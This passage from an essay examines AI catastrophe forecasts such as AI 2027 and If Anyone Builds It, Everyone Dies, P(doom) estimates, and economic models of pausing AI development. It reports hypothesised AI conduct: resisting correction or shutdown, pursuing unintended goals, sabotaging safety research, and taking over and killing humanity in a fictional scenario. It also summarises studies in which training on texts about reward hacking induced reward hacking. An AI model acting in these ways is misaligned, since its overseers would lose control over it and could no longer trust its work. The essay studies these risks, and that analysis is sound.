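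Defilippi ends by warning of what he calls despotic catastrophism. Politicians and companies, including those who helped create the danger, might also use a countdown to justify giving up individual freedoms for the sake of survival. Even when used in good faith, the Clock gives people no guidance on how to act on their fear. In 1953, with the hands at two minutes to midnight, Rabinowitch saw little hope of abolishing nuclear weapons and wrote that the most realistic response to the Soviet threat was to strengthen the West's armed forces.

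## AI catastrophe forecasts as public prophecies

Most people who prophesy an AI catastrophe fear superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human experts at every kind of thinking. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system may end up with goals that nobody intended. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes how the argument usually continues. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running and to gather resources, so it may resist attempts to correct it or switch it off, and a superintelligent system would probably succeed.

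Some forecasters say what will happen if people take a certain step, while others tell a story with specific dates or give a probability. The form of a forecast affects how people can respond to it and what would prove it wrong.

### A conditional warning

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had earlier proposed functional decision theory, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone, and they want governments to agree on a worldwide halt. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticizes them for presenting the catastrophe as a certainty rather than a probability. They are nearly certain about what would happen if superintelligence were built, but they do not predict that anyone will build it, so the book is a conditional warning.

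If governments heed the book and nobody ever builds superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares will not have said anything false, but nobody will be able to prove them right. Sceptics will say that superintelligence would have been harmless or impossible to build.

Readers can turn the warning into an unconditional prophecy by adding their own premise that superintelligence will be built. OpenAI and other large companies are openly working towards it. A reader who thinks one of them is bound to succeed will conclude that everyone is going to die, and will have as much reason to give up as someone who is certain that society will collapse. The book can move people to prevent the disaster only if they think they can stop superintelligence from being built.

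### A dated story with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story that begins in mid-2025 and runs month by month into the future. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals its best model in early 2027 and is soon only a few months behind. Over the year, OpenBrain's systems improve themselves until they are superintelligent. They also acquire goals of their own, and staff find signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research. After someone leaks the evidence to *The New York Times*, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to carry on.

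In the "race" ending, they carry on. The AI designs its successors to serve its own goals, runs more and more of the economy and the government, and kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer kind of AI. People keep control, though a small group may hold most of the power.

*AI 2027* says on its website that its story is not a recommendation and that "Our goal is predictive accuracy". A footnote denies any attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The project also aims to start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Lifland adds that a danger feels more pressing or real to people in a story than in an abstract argument. Dupuy would recognise this reasoning, since he thinks people know about disasters without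 believing in them.

Vivid detail makes a story less likely to come true. The authors had to give the fictional AI some particular goal, and Lifland recalls that they thought their choice had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. They also could not simply pick the most likely event at every step. If each month has a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none happens. But the chance of at least one in three years is about two in three, so a story without any would be misleading. A reader therefore has to judge the forecast by its general course of events rather than by every detail, which makes it easier for the authors to claim success.

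They wrote the race ending first and thought it more likely. Lifland gives several reasons for adding a second ending, including a worry that a single ending would make the authors seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a happy ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but they could not come up with political assumptions they found realistic.

### What happened to the date

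Many readers took 2027 as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that they did not know when developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At publication they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians, the dates they thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after, were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less can call it the most likely year and still think AGI will probably arrive in a different year.

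Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 when the story came out and later moved to 2030. He then brought his forecasts forward. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for a milestone before AGI, the "automated coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

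In the middle of 2026 the group compared its story with events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts real progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the story. The chapter on early 2026, which predicted that AI would automate much coding, was close, but the chapter on the following months was not, because China does not seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort as predicted. The group counts its forecast of public interest in AI as its biggest error. It expected AI to become a much more prominent concern than its chosen survey has recorded, though it suspects that the survey is a poor measure.

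The same update makes the group's forecasts conditional, like Bison Futé's traffic forecasts. They now predict when AI will reach each milestone *if* development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the group's members had not thought much about whether to allow for governments slowing AI down, and some had assumed that nothing would. A government slowdown would not prove the new forecasts wrong, but a politician who wants to know what will actually happen will have to estimate the chance of a slowdown herself.

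### Putting a number on doom

Researchers often express their fears as P(doom), the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that Kokotajlo had given a 70 per cent chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, which covers more than extinction. Lifland thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. Two forecasters can therefore agree about what is likely to happen and still give different figures, if only one of them counts a world in which people survive without power as doom.

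The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, show how someone could build such a figure. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

- Scientists never find out how to build extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy people.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such a goal.

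Humanity is lost only if all four safeguards fail. The forecaster estimates each safeguard's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the four numbers. If each chance is even, P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. Multiplication turns small disagreements about each safeguard into large ones about P(doom). Someone who gives each safeguard a 90 per cent chance of working gets one in ten thousand, while someone who gives each 10 per cent gets about 66 per cent.

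Cappelen and colleagues consider the most optimistic figures unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least about 5 per cent. Their method requires optimists to say which safeguard they are relying on. But it also lets a forecaster reach almost any answer, because nobody has good evidence for the individual numbers. Cappelen and colleagues accept that uncertainty about each safeguard produces a wide range for the total risk.

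The second safeguard is society's reaction to the danger. Leaving it out shows how much a forecast depends on it. The table lists four of the imaginary forecasters from *AI Survival Stories*, with the last column calculated from their other estimates.

| Forecaster | Chance of a ban | P(doom) | P(doom) if there is no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
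| Puts most hope in AI having safe goals | 20% | 21.6% | 27.0% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.3% | 12.5% |

Two people who publish figures of 68 per cent and 48 per cent may therefore hold the same view, when just one of them has allowed for a ban. People seldom say whether their figure allows for one. Even the last column includes some of society's reaction, since alarmed governments might fund better safety research, which would improve the third and fourth safeguards.

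A published figure may also change the chance of a ban. Suppose the forecaster in the second row is right about everything else, and that each percentage point in the figure she announces adds one point to the chance of a ban. If she announces 68.4 per cent, a ban becomes 68.4 per cent likely and the true risk falls to about 22 per cent. The accurate figure to announce is about 41 per cent, because a ban would then be 41 per cent likely and the risk would also be 41 per cent. This invented rule greatly exaggerates a forecaster's influence, because a single published number has little effect on a government. But if hundreds of experts give similar numbers and governments listen, the experts need to say whether they have counted the effect of their own warnings.

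Cappelen and colleagues think a ban may depend more on accidents than on argument. They imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts the research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. This is the paradox of the successful warning again, except that a safety system prevents the first disaster instead of a prophet. They suggest that campaigners should prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban, but they do not say that people should let any particular accident happen. Accidents do not reliably lead to bans, however, since car crashes kill more than a million people a year and people still buy bigger cars.

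### How close these forecasts come to Dupuy's method

Neither Dupuy nor his co-author Alexei Grinbaum seems to have applied enlightened doomsaying to AI catastrophe, so any comparison extends the method to a case they did not work out. Grinbaum has written about the ethics of AI, and in a 2024 paper on generative AI, he and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed applying to large language models a set of rules that biologists use for research that others could turn into weapons. This is ordinary precaution, which does not require treating the future as fixed.

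A prophet who followed Dupuy would say that loss of control over AI is already part of the future and that each year without it is a postponement. He would ask people to look back at the present from that disaster, and he would give the disaster only a tiny weight in the future he announced.

None of the AI forecasts does all this. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether anyone will build superintelligence, and their warning depends on it. P(doom) is the probability of one outcome among several, the kind of weight Dupuy ruled out in 2020. It is also usually far too large to serve as his ε. *AI 2027* branches at a vote, so it belongs to occurring time. A reader who stopped at the end of the race branch would come closest to hearing Anders's Noah, because she would have read an account of everyone's death as though it had happened. But *AI 2027* then offers another branch, and its website describes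 the scenario as one of many possible futures.

Their next scenario resembles the hopeful use of projected time. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo says that *AI 2040: Plan A* is a proposal and not a prediction. Lifland explains that in the scenario the American government acts as the authors hope it would, and that writing a story forces them to work out the rules an international agreement would need. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and openly.

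Pierre Massé's planners also used a desirable picture of the future to coordinate people, but most participants in his planning meetings gained if the others believed in it. An American company that slows down while a Chinese one does not may lose a great deal, so the proposed slowdown has to be verified. Inspectors would provide some of the coordination that Dupuy expects to come from a shared image of the future.

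### Warnings that may slow AI down

In 2026 some powerful people began to ask for slower AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September and proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill has not become law.

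If measures like these prevented a disaster, the forecasts would have been self-defeating. It is harder to say whether the forecasts prompted them. The employees' letter is about AI that automates AI research, which also drives the plot of *AI 2027*, and it appeared less than three weeks after Axios reported on the slowdown proposal. But many people at AI companies can see this automation in their own work, so the letter and the forecasts may have a common cause.

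Amodei's worry predates the two works of 2025. In a 2024 interview quoted by Cappelen and colleagues, he said there was no emergency yet, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". He expected industry to accept limits once someone had demonstrated a specific danger. His later change of position fits that expectation at least as well as it fits the influence of a book or a story. The Sanders–Casar bill is closest in content to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but thousands of other people had signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, so the resemblance does not show that the bill drew on their book in particular.

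Older cases offer firmer evidence. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and campaigning group, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. The same group helped to draft a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models, so the connection between the warning and the bill is plain. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

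Letters, speeches and bills do not slow AI development by themselves, so they have not yet made the forecasts self-defeating. Real progress has been slower than in *AI 2027*, but its authors do not attribute this to their warning. They now think part of the gap arose because they overestimated how much AI was helping researchers at the start of the story.

### Warnings that may speed AI up

Forecasts of powerful AI can also start a race to build it. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that *AI 2027* made frightening outcomes seem unavoidable and so made them more likely. The journal *Nature* had said in a 2023 editorial that talk of doom was fuelling competition between nations.

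A small game with invented figures shows how this could happen. Two governments each decide whether to race towards superintelligence. If both hold back, neither loses anything. If only one races, it loses 2 because of the danger, and the other loses 10 because its rival dominates it. If both race, each loses 6. A government that thinks its rival will race with probability *q* expects to lose 10*q* by holding back and 2 + 4*q* by racing, so it holds back only if *q* is below one third. If both governments trust a forecaster, they will race if she announces that both will race and hold back if she announces that both will hold back, so either forecast would prove correct.

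These figures assume that whoever wins the race can control what it has built. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that superintelligence would kill the winner's people as surely as the loser's. A government that fully believed them would have no reason to race, whatever its rival did. Forecasts are therefore most likely to cause a race among readers who expect AI to become enormously powerful but do not expect people to lose control of it.

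The American vice-president, JD Vance, gave an answer of this kind in a 2025 interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, in which he said he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The critical essay *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* concludes that if *AI 2027* was meant to make such people take a pause seriously, it failed completely. That is slightly overstated, since Vance did not rule out a pause. The interview does show that a careful reader of a warning against racing can still worry most about losing the race. It does not show that the story gave Vance the idea of a race, which American politicians had been talking about for years.

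Swoboda and colleagues examined a related charge, that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment, and found no evidence for it. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the fear. This is a sensible reading of a period when both rose together, though it does not rule out that talk of risk had a smaller effect. They were also writing about investment rather than how governments plan for war.

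### Text that trains the machines

A warning about AI might also help cause what it warns of, whether or not anyone believes it. Developers train language models to predict large amounts of human writing, including novels, articles and forecasts about AI that turns against people. A model that has learned how AI behaves from this text might behave the same way when a developer gives it the role of an AI assistant.

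Researchers have started to test this. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), a team at Anthropic wrote artificial documents that discussed AI systems cheating to get high scores but gave no examples for a model to copy. Models trained on documents that described the cheating as typical became more likely to cheat. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the worst of this behaviour.

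In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, varying how much of the text was about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Extra documents about bad behaviour made the models choose harmful actions more often in test questions, while extra documents about good behaviour reduced the rate of harmful choices from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

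The experiments support the idea that writing about AI can influence AI, at least in small models and with documents that researchers wrote for the purpose. They do not show that one well-known forecast has made any commercial model more dangerous, since it is a tiny part of what such a model learns from. The results also suggest a remedy that does not require forecasters to keep quiet. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose the rumours its depositors hear, developers choose the training text, so they can leave out some of the frightening stories or add many more about AI that behaves well.

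### Critics who reject the forecasts

These effects matter less if the forecasts are groundless, as El Louadi argues they are. In November 2025, he wrote that nobody had seen an AI improve itself in a sustained way and that people had designed every major advance. He noted that companies were spending far more for smaller gains. On one widely used test of knowledge, the best score rose by 16.1 points in 2021 but by 3.6 points in 2025.

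The test result is weak evidence, because scores already near 100 cannot rise by much. The point about self-improvement has weakened since he made it. According to the group's mid-2026 update, surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that AI had gone from making their coding 1.25 times as fast to four times as fast within seven months. Kokotajlo allows for exaggeration and puts the current figure at about two. Either way, AI is speeding up the work that produces better AI, although people still direct it. El Louadi also says that both 2025 works present humanity's destruction or obsolescence as almost certain, but *AI 2027* does not describe its own story that way.

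Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They found that the papers made many bold claims with little support, often described AI as though it were a human rival, and seldom discussed who would own the machines, supply the electricity or write the laws. The review covered only articles found in two academic databases up to September 2024, so it did not assess *AI 2027* or the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Its criticism that politics is missing fits *AI 2027* rather badly, since much of that story is about governments, spies and power stations.

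Both sets of critics think the forecasts do harm even if nobody acts on them directly. El Louadi says that they draw money and attention away from unemployment, surveillance and the power of a few companies, and that people come to accept these problems as necessary to avoid something worse. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction did not make readers less worried about present harms, which is evidence against the claim about attention. But the experiments don't show whether the forecasts displace other concerns in a parliament, where time for new laws is limited.

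Bareis and colleagues also borrow an objection from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who criticised writers on new technology for a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". He accuses them of first saying that a problem would follow if a machine could do something, then inadvertently dropping the "if" and discussing the problem as though the machine existed. Forecasters who keep their conditions explicit can answer this objection. Dupuy cannot answer it in the same way, because he wants people to drop the "if" deliberately. Anyone who applied his method to AI would have to defend doing so openly.

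## Choosing a policy on AI risk: doomsaying compared with cost-benefit precaution

A government that takes forecasts of AI catastrophe seriously must choose whether to let companies develop much stronger AI as fast as they like, make them slow down, or stop them. An economist would compare what people stand to gain and lose under each option. A follower of Dupuy would ask people to treat the catastrophe as part of their future and to act so that it does not happen.

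### Growth against extinction

The American economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. In his simplest model, the AI raises consumption at a yearly rate *g* and has a yearly chance *δ* of ending the world. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of *e^(gT)*, and the chance that humanity is still alive is *e^(−δT)*. People should carry on as long as

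*δ × v ≤ g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today, because official figures value a year of life at about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

Suppose the AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. Extinction would be a loss worth six times people's consumption, so using the AI for one more year has an expected cost of 6 per cent of consumption and a gain of 10 per cent. They should continue. If the risk is 2 per cent, the expected cost is 12 per cent and they should stop at once. The break-even risk today is 10 divided by 6, or about 1.7 per cent a year.

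As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption, so *v* rises until they should stop. In Jones's model, *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When it is 2 or 3, welfare has an upper limit, however much a person consumes.

| Yearly risk | *γ* | Years of AI growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
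|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 | 40 | 55 | 33 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Jones calls the two yearly risks "completely made up" and uses them to show which quantities matter. Doubling the risk can reduce the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero.

The answer changes again if AI improves medicine. In slides from November, Jones (2025) reports that even people with a *γ* of 3 should accept a one-time 25 per cent risk of extinction if AI would halve their death rate. He reasons that a person can die of cancer or of AI, and only the total risk matters. That is true for one person's own survival, but extinction would also kill everyone else.

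In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates that launching superintelligence immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the probability of it killing everyone was below about 97 per cent. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. An immediate launch therefore raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the probability that it kills everyone. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

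Bostrom does not recommend launching at such odds, because waiting may make the launch safer. In most of his cases the best delay is a few years at most, but it is longer when the danger is very high and safety research is slow. He also counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Even for the living, life expectancy is a poor guide on its own. A launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would also raise average life expectancy, but hardly anyone would approve of it. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

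### How much to spend on safety

A government that will not stop AI can still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats this as a choice between consuming income now and spending some of it to reduce a single risk of extinction some years ahead. If *s* is the share of income that people should spend on safety, then

*s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V*

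Here *δ* is the risk that remains after the spending, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The term *η* measures how well the spending works, as the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones starts with cautious figures of 0.01 for *η*, 1 per cent for *δ* and 180 for *V*, which is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three gives 1.8 per cent, so people should spend nearly 2 per cent of their income on reducing the risk.

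His full calculation gives a much higher figure. He assumes a 1 per cent risk that arrives in ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of their national income to limit a Covid-19 death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Jones's 15.8 per cent figure places no value on future generations. When he counts one future generation as large as the present population, the share rises to 29.5 per cent.

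Nobody knows how well spending to reduce AI risk works, so Jones ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of income across the runs. In about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

### A pause with a rival a year behind

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines how productive safety research is, which Jones had to guess. Gan imagines a regulator who promises both a ceiling on the danger in any month and a deadline for AI development. Under the deadline, no advance may arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up.

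The figures come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Gan stresses that they are judgments rather than estimates. At full speed, companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. Gan sets the ceiling at just under 5 per cent a month for three companies together.

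Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as that ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If companies put all their computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would last at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can fulfil both promises.

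Gan also describes a plan that can keep them. Companies spend the first year only on safety research. Because the supply of computing power keeps growing during that year, they can then develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of their computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The plan works if the research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

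### A break-even example

An example with invented figures shows why people who agree on the method can still disagree about the policy. Suppose that much stronger AI would bring humanity 10 units of benefit if all goes well, and that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, going ahead at full speed is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* on average. This is positive only if *p* is below 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent.

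Suppose also that companies could develop AI more slowly, which would lower the benefit to 8 and cut the risk by three quarters. The table gives the average value of each policy.

| Risk at full speed | Full speed | Slower | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 9.0 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 1 per cent | −0.1 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 5 per cent | −40.5 | −4.6 | 0 |
| 50 per cent | −495 | −118 | 0 |

Full speed is best if the risk is below about 0.26 per cent, slowing down is best between that and 3.2 per cent, and stopping is best above 3.2 per cent. Published estimates fall in all three ranges. Some sceptics think the risk is negligible, median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, and a few forecasters put it above 50 per cent. The best policy depends as much on the size of the loss. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100 units instead of 1,000, the break-even risk for full speed would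 rise to about 9 per cent. If the loss were a million units because people counted all future generations, the break-even risk would fall to one in 100,000.

A cautious government could give extra weight to the worst case. Under maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes, it would stop. But maximin ranks full speed and the slower programme equally, because both could end in a loss of 1,000. A milder rule picks the policy that does best at the highest probability of catastrophe that officials find credible. Under this rule, they would slow down if they accepted estimates from 0.1 to 3 per cent, and stop if they accepted estimates up to 5 per cent. The rule does not need an agreed probability, but someone has to decide which high estimates to exclude.

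### What a prophet of doom would advise

In his 2022 essay on slow catastrophe, Dupuy lists AI with synthetic biology and nanobiotechnology as part of a path he considers extremely dangerous. A prophet who followed his method would announce the loss of control over AI in the same words whether its probability was 0.1 or 50 per cent. People would stop discussing the benefit of 10 units, since they do not weigh a technology's advantages while mourning its victims.

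Dupuy is less clear about what the audience should then do. He said in 2005 that when an ecosystem nears a tipping point, people must avoid crossing it "at any cost". If stronger AI has such a tipping point, they should stop developing it. But he also says people can keep postponing a catastrophe, and developing AI more slowly might do that too.

The method can also produce the opposite advice, to build superintelligence sooner. Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone alive will otherwise die of something. He also thinks that superintelligence could help people defend themselves against new bioweapons. A prophet could therefore announce a terrible pandemic as part of the future and urge AI companies to hurry. Dupuy similarly wrote in 2022 that transhumanists regard failing to escape the present human condition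 as a catastrophe no less fatal than extinction. A government that heard both prophecies would have to compare their probabilities to choose between them.

### An event with no track record

Nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. The lack of such frequencies was one of Dupuy's main complaints against cost-benefit analysis, and it is a good complaint here. In Jones's first model, people should use AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 per cent and not at all if it is 2 per cent, but nobody today has evidence that could distinguish between those two risks.

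An analyst can reply that she only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below the break-even point, and that she can look for evidence of this, most obviously from safety tests. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its real chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80 per cent risk, if nobody improves it, will pass five such tests in a row only about three times in 10,000, so the tests would quickly expose the worst systems. But a system with a 1 per cent risk would pass all five 95 times in 100, and one with a 0.1 per cent risk would do so more than 99 times in 100. In the invented example, these two systems call for different policies, but the analyst could hardly tell them apart from their test results.

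The doomsayer avoids the problem by ignoring the probability of catastrophe, but he still has to weigh the evidence when he chooses to warn about AI rather than an alien invasion.

### When experts disagree

Doomsaying is attractive for a divided government because officials who will never agree on a probability could still agree to act as if the catastrophe were coming. But those who put the risk at one in a thousand would want to know why they had to make the same sacrifices as those who put it at one in two.

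Cost-benefit analysis can sometimes find a policy that both groups support, such as spending much more on making AI safe, even when they disagree about whether to stop it. Jones's results on spending change much more gradually with the level of risk than his results on stopping. He finds that people should spend 8.3 per cent of their income on safety if the risk is 0.5 per cent, and 23.2 per cent if it is 2 per cent. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, however, his other assumptions imply that they should spend nothing.

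A policy can also change as people learn. Gan cites Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, who found that a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee. In Gan's own scenario, better evidence about the productivity of safety research reduces customers' losses. If the regulator can rule out only a productivity below 69 per cent of the assumed level, customers lose 13 per cent of five-year services. If it can rule out any productivity below the assumed level, they lose 4.1 per cent.

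Models of this kind can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as coding errors. Houlden, in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, added pauses to Jones's model and published a table of the best ones. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, and the corrected results included pauses in some cases where the table had none. This is a reason to be wary of a policy that depends on one such table. But Houlden could find the mistake and say exactly what it changed, which is much harder to do with a prophecy.

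### Rival developers

Both methods work best for a single decision-maker. In Jones's models, one planner chooses for everybody, and Dupuy's method relies on a community that shares one picture of its future. But AI developers compete with each other, and Cappelen and colleagues point out that a lasting ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country and company wants the benefits of stronger AI for itself.

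Economists have a standard explanation for why a company might take more risk than the public would want. Suppose one company would receive 2 of the 10 units of benefit in the invented example, and its owners would bear 10 of the 1,000 units of loss. The owners would expect to gain from going ahead unless the risk is above 2/12, or about 17 per cent, while the limit for humanity is 1 per cent. Jones recognises this problem and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. A tax or liability rule could bring the company's limit closer to everyone else's without requiring its owners to imagine the catastrophe.

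A doomsayer could answer that extinction would kill the owners as well, so fear might unite rivals despite their competing financial interests. That is a reasonable hope and probably his best answer on competition. But Dupuy's 2022 essay includes an argument against it, taken from the investor Peter Thiel, whose approach Dupuy describes as that of an enlightened doomsayer. In the example, an investor secretly gives capitalism a 10 per cent chance of surviving. A share that will be worth $100 if capitalism survives should therefore be worth $10 to him. But money will be useless if capitalism collapses, so he ignores that possibility and pays close to $100. Dupuy concludes that a hidden expectation of catastrophe helped to inflate the great financial bubbles.

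The same reasoning could apply to AI companies. A shareholder gains nothing by allowing for a future in which everyone is dead, so a high share price doesn't show that investors think AI is safe. An executive who believes in the catastrophe may likewise bet everything on the one future in which the company wins and keeps its AI under control. Dupuy's method works only if rivals imagine the disaster in a way that makes them all more careful, and he has no way to ensure this.

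Gan represents the rival crudely, as a 12-month limit on how long the leading country can delay. The regulator can at least work out from this limit how much safety work there is time for, but not how to persuade the rival to wait as well.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom writes that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence that worked as people hoped might save many of them. Even on the very generous assumption that it could prevent all these deaths from the day of its launch, a year's delay would lose 62 million lives, or about 0.8 per cent of the eight billion people alive. On a simple count of lives, the delay would still save more people than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.

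This calculation supports a short delay even for someone who cares a great deal about the benefits. It also gives a reason to end the delay once safety research lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, because that reduction would not justify the deaths caused by waiting. A prophet who leaves out the benefits cannot determine when the delay should end, and sick people who hope for a cure could fairly object that he has ignored their interests.

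Dupuy's moral reply would be Jonas's rule against gambling with the existence of humankind. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, but such a patient accepts the risk only for himself. Jonas's rule is a good reason to count future generations and to ask for consent, but it does not settle whether to delay, because people who would die during a long delay have not consented to it either.

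### Which measure, and for how long

Cappelen and colleagues list several possible bans to prevent an AI catastrophe, each more radical than the last. Countries could forbid AI stronger than today's, ban all machine learning, or even outlaw programming languages. A government that believes it must prevent the catastrophe, and refuses to weigh that goal against anything else, has no reason to stop at the mildest ban. If it rejects the stricter bans because they would do too much harm, it is doing cost-benefit analysis.

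Timing matters too, and a loud warning may lead people to act at a bad moment. A pause gives researchers time to make later systems safer, but people remain exposed to the system they already have. In Gan's model, a month of pause is worth having only if

*m × A > w*

where *m* is the rate at which safety research reduces later danger, *A* is the danger still ahead and *w* is the danger of standing still for a month. Early in the 18 months, *A* is large and *w* is tiny. If companies keep their usual amount of safety research, further delay starts to increase the total risk just before month 16. By then the current system is dangerous in itself, and there is little danger left ahead for new research to reduce.

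Slowing AI development can do harm at any stage if safety research is useless. Gan considers a rule that slows companies down by giving most of the computing power to customers and safety researchers. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous system for longer. Bostrom adds that a government might drive research underground or into the army, and that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban.

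These results depend on Gan's assumptions, and a different model could give other dates. A regulator can still use them to ask useful questions, such as what researchers will do with the extra time. The prophet does not help with such questions. He also cannot say when the alarm can end, since he thinks the disaster will come as soon as people relax. He may be right about nuclear weapons, which will always be possible to build. But if researchers find a reliable way to control AI, permanent alarm would only keep people from using it.

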